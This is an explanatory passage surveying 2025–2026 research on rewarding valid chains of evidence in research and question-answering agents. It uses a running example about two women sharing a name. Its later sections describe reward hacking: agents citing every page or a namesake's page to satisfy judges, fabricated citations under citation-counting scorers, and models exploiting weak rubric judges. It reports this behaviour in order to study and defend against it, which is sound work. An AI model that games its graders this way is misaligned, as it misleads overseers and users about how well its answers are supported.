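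Copying is suitable when one passage contains the answer. A model that reports a drug's dose should keep the original number and units, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain reward for supported sentences works well for applications that need quotations. Copying is less suitable when the answer depends on several documents. Suppose one leaflet warns against taking a drug with any blood thinner, and a patient's record lists warfarin without identifying it as one. A model that only copies would give the patient both sentences but would not warn that this patient should not take the drug.

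## Which rewards and training data favour valid chains of evidence?

To warn the patient about warfarin, a model has to connect the leaflet with the medical record through a third fact, that warfarin is a blood thinner. Rewarding the right final answer encourages the warning, but a lucky guess gets the same reward. Some researchers therefore also reward the links that lead to an answer. Others change the training data to include pairs of nearly identical document sets, only one of which contains a needed link.

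### Checking every link

Research agents often train on questions that take many steps to answer but have short answers, because these are easy to check. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can take shortcuts in this kind of training. One question leads from a charity through a hospital, a city of stone buildings and a bus station to a scenic road beside a river, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct final answers correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, which would have earned it the full reward. But it never identified the city, Kingston in Ontario, and its reasoning suggested Ottawa or St. Paul.

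Their alternative, *Citation-aware Rubric Rewards* (CaRR), also scores the earlier steps, using a *rubric*, or list of criteria for marking an answer. Suppose the question is "A court fined a woman for insider trading in 2019, and a ferry company made her its finance director in March 2024. Which freight company did the ferry company's finance director sign a charter with that May?" Before training, a language model splits the question into single-step statements, with a placeholder for each unknown. E0 is the answer, E1 is the woman and E2 is the ferry company.

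| Statement | Note that supports it |
|---|---|
| A court fined E1 for insider trading in 2019. | C |
| E2 is a ferry company. | A |
| E2 made E1 its finance director in March 2024. | A |
| The finance director of E2 signed a charter with E0 in May 2024. | B |

Once the agent has answered, CaRR scores the answer in three steps:

1. A judge model looks for the name of each unknown in the final answer. A statement stays in the running only if the answer names everyone and everything it mentions.
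2. The judge fills in the names and checks each remaining statement against the pages that the answer cites. It reads the cited pages together, so a statement can draw support from more than one.
3. A program builds a graph that links each supported statement to the names in it. Starting from the answer, it follows the links and counts the statements it can reach.

The third step stops an agent from collecting facts that have nothing to do with its answer. Suppose the agent names Ola Brandt as the woman and cites a page about Brandt's fine. That page supports the statement about the fine, but no page shows that the ferry company appointed Brandt. The graph contains no path from Brandt to Norrick Freight, so the fine doesn't count.

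The chain score is the share of statements that the program can reach:

chain score = connected statements / all statements

The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and the reward compares each chain score with the best one in the group:

reward = (1 − α) × C + α × C × (chain score / best chain score in the group)

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. α is the weight of the chain, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.3. Suppose one attempt correctly answers "Norrick Freight" and cites Notes A and B but not the court record. It connects three of the four statements, so its chain score is 0.75. If the best attempt connects all four, the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. The training method, C-GRPO, then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

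The formula still gives 0.7 to a right answer without any evidence. If all eight attempts miss the same link, dividing by the best score gives them all the full reward, so training does not discourage the omission.

### What the chain reward changed

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 2,234 questions built from random paths through a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and their relations. They tested the models on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require web searches. The table shows the share of BrowseComp questions that the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters, answered correctly under each of two limits on how much text it could process.

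| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for the answer | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for the answer and the chain | 17.9% | 24.8% |

Reinforcement learning used the lower limit. Under the higher limit, the model rewarded only for its answers did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. It had learned to stop early, and its number of searches had fallen during training. With the chain reward, the number of searches fell at first and then kept rising.

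Even the version with the chain reward documented only about half of the chain behind its correct answers. On a set of questions that all three versions answered correctly, it connected an average of 5.2 out of about 10 statements to its answer, compared with 4.5 for the fine-tuned version and 4.0 for the answer-only version.

Some of its links were also weak. One BrowseComp question describes a spy who accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers. The agent found a page on which an old acquaintance recognised the spy. In its reasoning, it noted that this differed from the question, but it cited the page anyway, and its final answer was right.

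The researchers also removed parts of the method in experiments with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model at the higher limit. BrowseComp-ZH is a similar set of questions in Chinese.

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.5% | 24.7% |
| Without the check for names | 16.5% | 23.2% |
| Without the check for connections | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| Reward for the answer only | 14.7% | 17.5% |
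| Chain reward for wrong answers too | 13.3% | 14.0% |

The connection check mattered more than the name check. Without the connection check, agents learned to find entities that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. Rewarding the chains behind wrong answers was worse than ignoring chains, because wrong answers then often scored above average early in training. The weight given to the chain reward, α, also mattered. With α at 0.1, the model answered only 13.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly, though this is a single comparison and may partly reflect chance.

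The training also helped with open-ended reports. On DeepResearch Bench, which grades reports out of 100, the larger model scored 42.0, compared with 39.3 for the answer-only version and 37.5 before reinforcement learning. A Gemini model graded the reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. Those grades are weak evidence about false connections, because a report that treats two namesakes as one can still be thorough, insightful and easy to read.

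*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical agent that earns credit for a correct answer only if its reasoning is faithful to the evidence. Without this rule, the agent's fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, and without any reward for faithfulness, it rose to 28.5%. Accuracy stayed at about 75% in all three cases, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the increase in fabrication.

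### A complete path through two different women

A chain can be fully connected and still be false. Suppose another attempt at the ferry question cites Note C as well as Notes A and B. The judge finds support for the fine in Note C and for the appointment in Note A. Both notes name "Ana Quorle", so the graph has one entry for what may be two women. The program reaches all four statements, and the attempt earns 1. An attempt that left out the court record because the notes don't establish whether the women are the same person would earn 0.925.

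None of the steps checks whether the pages describe the same person. CaRR also doesn't require the intermediate names to match those used to build the question. An agent could therefore identify the wrong woman along the way and still earn the full reward if its final answer was right.

Joining sources because they share a name does little harm in training, where the question itself says that one person fits both descriptions. A user who supplies three notes hasn't said that they describe the same person, but an agent trained on thousands of questions in which a shared name completed the chain of evidence may still join them.

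A possible repair is to give each note its own Quorle in the graph and add a statement that the two are the same woman. The judge would accept that statement only if the cited pages contained more evidence than a matching name, such as a shared birth date. Otherwise, the path from Norrick Freight would end at the finance director, and the fine would not count. Other linking premises, such as that she still held the post on 20 May, could also become statements. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a version.

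### Rewarding a match with labelled answers

In *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model labels each sentence it writes with its sources and a *TROVE* category (quotation, compression or inference). The reward depends on how closely the result matches a reference answer.

The ReFInE dataset has 22,634 examples, each with a question, several documents and a long answer. GPT-4o generated candidate source sentences and labels, and experts then checked whether the sources supported each sentence and whether the labels were right. Annotators had already removed responses that declined to answer, so the dataset has few or no examples of a model declining because its sources are insufficient.

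After fine-tuning on part of this dataset, the model went through reinforcement learning with a two-part reward:

- The *content* part compares each sentence the model writes with the most similar sentence in the reference answer. It measures how many words they share in the same order and averages the result over the model's sentences.
- The *provenance* part goes through the reference sentences instead. It finds the most similar sentence the model wrote and computes F1 for its sources and labels. A source counts only if the document, the sentence and the label all match.

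GenProve, which has 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 51.2% on new examples. The best of the 14 other models, GLM-4.5, reached 44.6%, and GPT-5 reached 17.9%. But GenProve was trained on thousands of answers with the same kind of labels, while the other models received only instructions and one worked example. Part of GenProve's lead may therefore come from fitting this dataset's labelling conventions.

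Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the provenance result, since the model had already reached 50.5% before reinforcement learning. The reward did more for overall quality, raising a judge model's score from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. When Wei and colleagues removed the content part of the reward, provenance F1 rose to 60.3% but overall quality fell to 2.71, so good provenance scores can accompany worse answers.

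Inference remained the weakest category:

| Label | Judge model's score for GenProve (out of 5) | People's score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 4.43 | 4.16 |
| Compression | 2.45 | 2.57 |
| Inference | 1.40 | 1.94 |

The judge model gave no other model more than 0.79 for inference. These scores combine several failures, because an answer that labels no inferences gets zero if the reference contains one. They do not measure how many of the inferences a model drew were false.

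The reward can also discourage a valid inference that the reference answer lacks. Suppose the reference repeats Notes A and B. A model that repeats both sentences gets a content score of 1. If it adds Claim 1, "Quorle signed the charter", the only words the new sentence shares in the same order with Note B are "signed" and "charter", so it scores about 0.19 and the average falls to about 0.73. The provenance part doesn't change, because the two original sentences still match the reference. Claim 2 would lower the content score similarly, so the reward does not distinguish the valid addition from the false one.

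If the reference answer contained Claim 1, a model that left it out would lose provenance credit. This kind of training can therefore teach inference, but only as well as the reference answers demonstrate it.

### Writing the criteria from the evidence

A reward does not need a reference answer if it has suitable criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence before writing the research question and criteria, whereas most developers start with a question and ask a model what a good report on it should contain. The system starts with a topic, divides it into smaller and smaller questions, and keeps only those for which it finds supporting documents. A language model then uses the resulting *evidence tree* to write the research question and the criteria for marking a report, and another model checks them.

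Taking the criteria from the tree seems to improve them. The researchers trained the same model on the same questions with criteria from different sources and averaged its scores on three sets of research tasks. It scored 67.1 with criteria from the tree, 64.8 with criteria written from the question alone, and 63.3 with criteria written from the question and a new search. After longer training, it averaged 68.3, about the same as DR Tulu's 68.2, and used 750 GPU hours compared with DR Tulu's 9,700.

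The system produces factual and logical criteria. The factual criteria come with supporting documents. The logical criteria, which concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning, do not, and they make up 42% of the total. They are the most likely to cover a cross-source claim, but the judge has no evidence to check them against. If a criterion required a report to "explain how the finance director's past relates to the charter", the report might satisfy it with a fluent version of Claim 3, that Norrick won the charter because of Quorle's past.

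A false connection would also lower the reward only slightly. The criteria account for half of the total reward, and each question has about seven of them. If they are weighted equally, completely failing one lowers the reward by 0.5/7, or about 0.07. If no criterion covers the connection, this part of the reward does not change.

Zhu and colleagues tested their criteria on 750 reports by replacing three to five facts in each, such as names or dates, with plausible errors. The original report scored higher than the altered one in 93.9% of cases with criteria from the tree, and in 86.8% with criteria from a question and a search. A test for false connections would have to keep every fact and change only how the report joins them, such as by adding "because" between two true statements.

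### Training with a link removed

To learn when a connection lacks support, a model needs examples in which the link is missing. The training data for the checker FactCG includes such examples, made by deleting one link from a document. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that answer questions in *FaithRL*. They trained on a version of MuSiQue in which some questions have all the documents they need and others do not. For testing, they removed exactly one necessary document from questions in *HotpotQA* and a similar dataset. The remaining documents were about the right subject, so a model could not detect the gap by topic alone.

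Their reward depends on how the model performed before training. If x is the share of questions it got right and y the share for which it invented an answer, the rewards are:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, or refusal when a document is missing | +y |
| Refusal when the documents are sufficient | 0 |
| Wrong or invented answer | −x |

They also score each step of the model's reasoning. When an attempt does better than average, only steps that draw on the necessary documents get credit. When it does worse, only steps that stray from those documents are penalized.

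With Qwen2.5-7B, this training left 7.3% of answers wrong or invented across the three sets, compared with 14.4% when the reward depended only on a correct result. The share of correct results, including proper refusals, was almost the same, at 82.4% and 82.8%. Most of the reduction in invented answers came from the rewards in the table. Without step scoring, the share of invented answers was 8.8%, but correct results fell to 79.8%.

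Step scoring shares a weakness with CaRR. It checks which documents a step uses, but not whether the step follows from them. If Notes A and C were both necessary, a step that treated the two Quorles as one woman would pass. The method also assumes that each question has a single chain of evidence, so it could deny credit to a sound argument that uses a different one.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes missing evidence harder to spot by replacing the supporting passages with others that a search engine returned for the same question, while keeping the number of passages constant. The same question can appear in training both with and without its evidence. The model must first declare whether the evidence is sufficient, then either quote it and answer or warn the user that any answer comes from memory. The table compares this method with two earlier ones on *HotpotQA*, all starting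 from Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Right answer when the evidence is there | Refusal or warning when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

TrustAlign made the model decline to answer almost every question. ARENA's reward did not account for missing evidence, and the model learned to answer even when evidence was missing. GRACE slightly improved both the rate of right answers and the rate of refusals and warnings. On questions about scientific papers, however, it raised refusals and warnings from 42.2% to 74.9%, while right answers fell from 78.8% to 74.3%.

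In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly refused 95% of the time when random passages replaced the supporting one, but plausible passages on the same topic confused them more. A model learns little from an example with a missing link if everything else in the example also looks wrong.

*DeFacto* (2025) describes training that uses counterfactual versions of images, rewards the answer "Unknown" and penalises unsupported guesses. *CRiT-QA* (2026) rewrites MuSiQue's chains of evidence around fictional entities, so the right answer changes with the documents. It is a test set, but the same procedure could produce training examples in which the documents contradict the expected link.

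### Three versions of the Quorle notes

The Quorle notes need only small changes to become a training example. Note C now gives the birth date of the woman in court as 4 May 1971. A new Note D, from the company register, lists Ana Quorle as the only finance director of Port Ebble Ferries from March to December 2024. Note D has three versions: one gives the director's birth date as 4 May 1971, one gives her office address instead of a birth date, and one gives her birth date as 9 August 1983.

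The question is: "Who signed the charter, and had a court fined that person for insider trading?" Naming Quorle as the signer should earn a point in every version, because the register shows that she held the post alone on 20 May. Without that point, a model could learn to decline the whole question whenever one part of it lacks evidence. The reward for the second part should depend on the version:

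| Answer about the fine | Same birth date | No birth date | Different birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court almost certainly fined the finance director | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The notes do not show whether the two women are the same | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The court almost certainly fined someone else | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the three versions are equally common, a model that always joins the women averages −0.33, and one that always says it doesn't know averages 0.33. Only a model that compares the birth dates can average 1. Claim 3 should earn −1 in every version, because none of them contains evidence about why Norrick won the charter.

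The size of the penalty determines how cautious the model becomes. Take just the versions with the same birth date and with none, and let −c be the reward for a false link. If the model is unsure which version it has read, asserting the link has the higher expected reward only when:

odds that the notes support the link > 1 + c

With a penalty of 1, the odds of being right must exceed 2 to 1 for answering to be worthwhile. Under Gui and colleagues' rewards, they must exceed 1 + x/y. Qwen2.5-7B's results on MuSiQue before training, 59.2% right and 16.3% invented, would put this threshold at about 4.6 to 1, or an 82% chance of being right. GRACE gives 0.5 for both a false answer and a needless refusal, and its highest reward for a correct answer with evidence, so answering can be worthwhile even when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. That may suit trivia, but it is too lenient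 for an accusation. The penalty would have to be 19 to require the 20 to 1 odds suggested earlier for the insider-trading link. A penalty that large could push a model into the "abstention trap" described in *KARL*, so developers might need to raise it gradually or apply it only to damaging claims.

A full dataset would need thousands of such sets, with common and rare names and other kinds of missing premise. In one variant, the register could show that Quorle left on 10 May, so naming her as the signer would no longer earn the point. Gui et al. and Zhao et al. removed whole documents or passages, but did not deliberately build cases in which only a person's identity was in doubt.

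### How models can game these rewards

An agent can try to satisfy CaRR by citing every page it has seen and leaving the judge to find support among them. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues use at most 20 cited pages per answer. The cap makes this strategy harder, but a single page about a namesake can still complete a false chain.

Evaluators that count citations without checking them create a similar incentive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number. The scorer preferred answers from models trained further after the initial stage 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. When a prompt asked for sources, those models also fabricated far more citations, while the three base models fabricated fewer. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may have caused this, but that the study cannot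 prove it because it did not vary the reward during training. The models may have just been following the instruction to cite.

A model can also learn to produce what its judge mistakenly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were judged unmet by all three stronger models.

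| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger judge greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it, and both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In 33% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In a chain of evidence, this would mean accepting a conclusion despite a missing link. In another 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated. A judge that fills gaps in this way could itself supply the claim that the two Quorles are the same.

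When people reviewed the decisions of CaRR's judge on ten answers, they found it correct on 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the statements. But all ten answers came from the agent before reinforcement learning gave it a chance to adapt to the judge, so the review doesn't show how accurate the judge is on answers produced after that training.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

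judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Gaming occurs when training increases the bias term. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes detecting this by grading answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge throughout training. A growing difference between their scores is a warning sign, though a constant difference is harmless. This works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the bias, since otherwise both scores rise together.

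Mahmoud and colleagues found another warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model improved according to the stronger models, and stopped shrinking at roughly the point where that improvement ended. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, but a developer training with that judge could have used the gap to stop in time.

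Other defences change the criteria. The method in *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of them at each training step, so the list varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty criteria before training begins.

Even a strong judge cannot enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge in training, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models that graded without it preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Every criterion in their data rewarded something an answer should contain. Rubrics can also include criteria that lower the score, such as "The answer treats two people as the same without evidence beyond their name" for cross-source claims.
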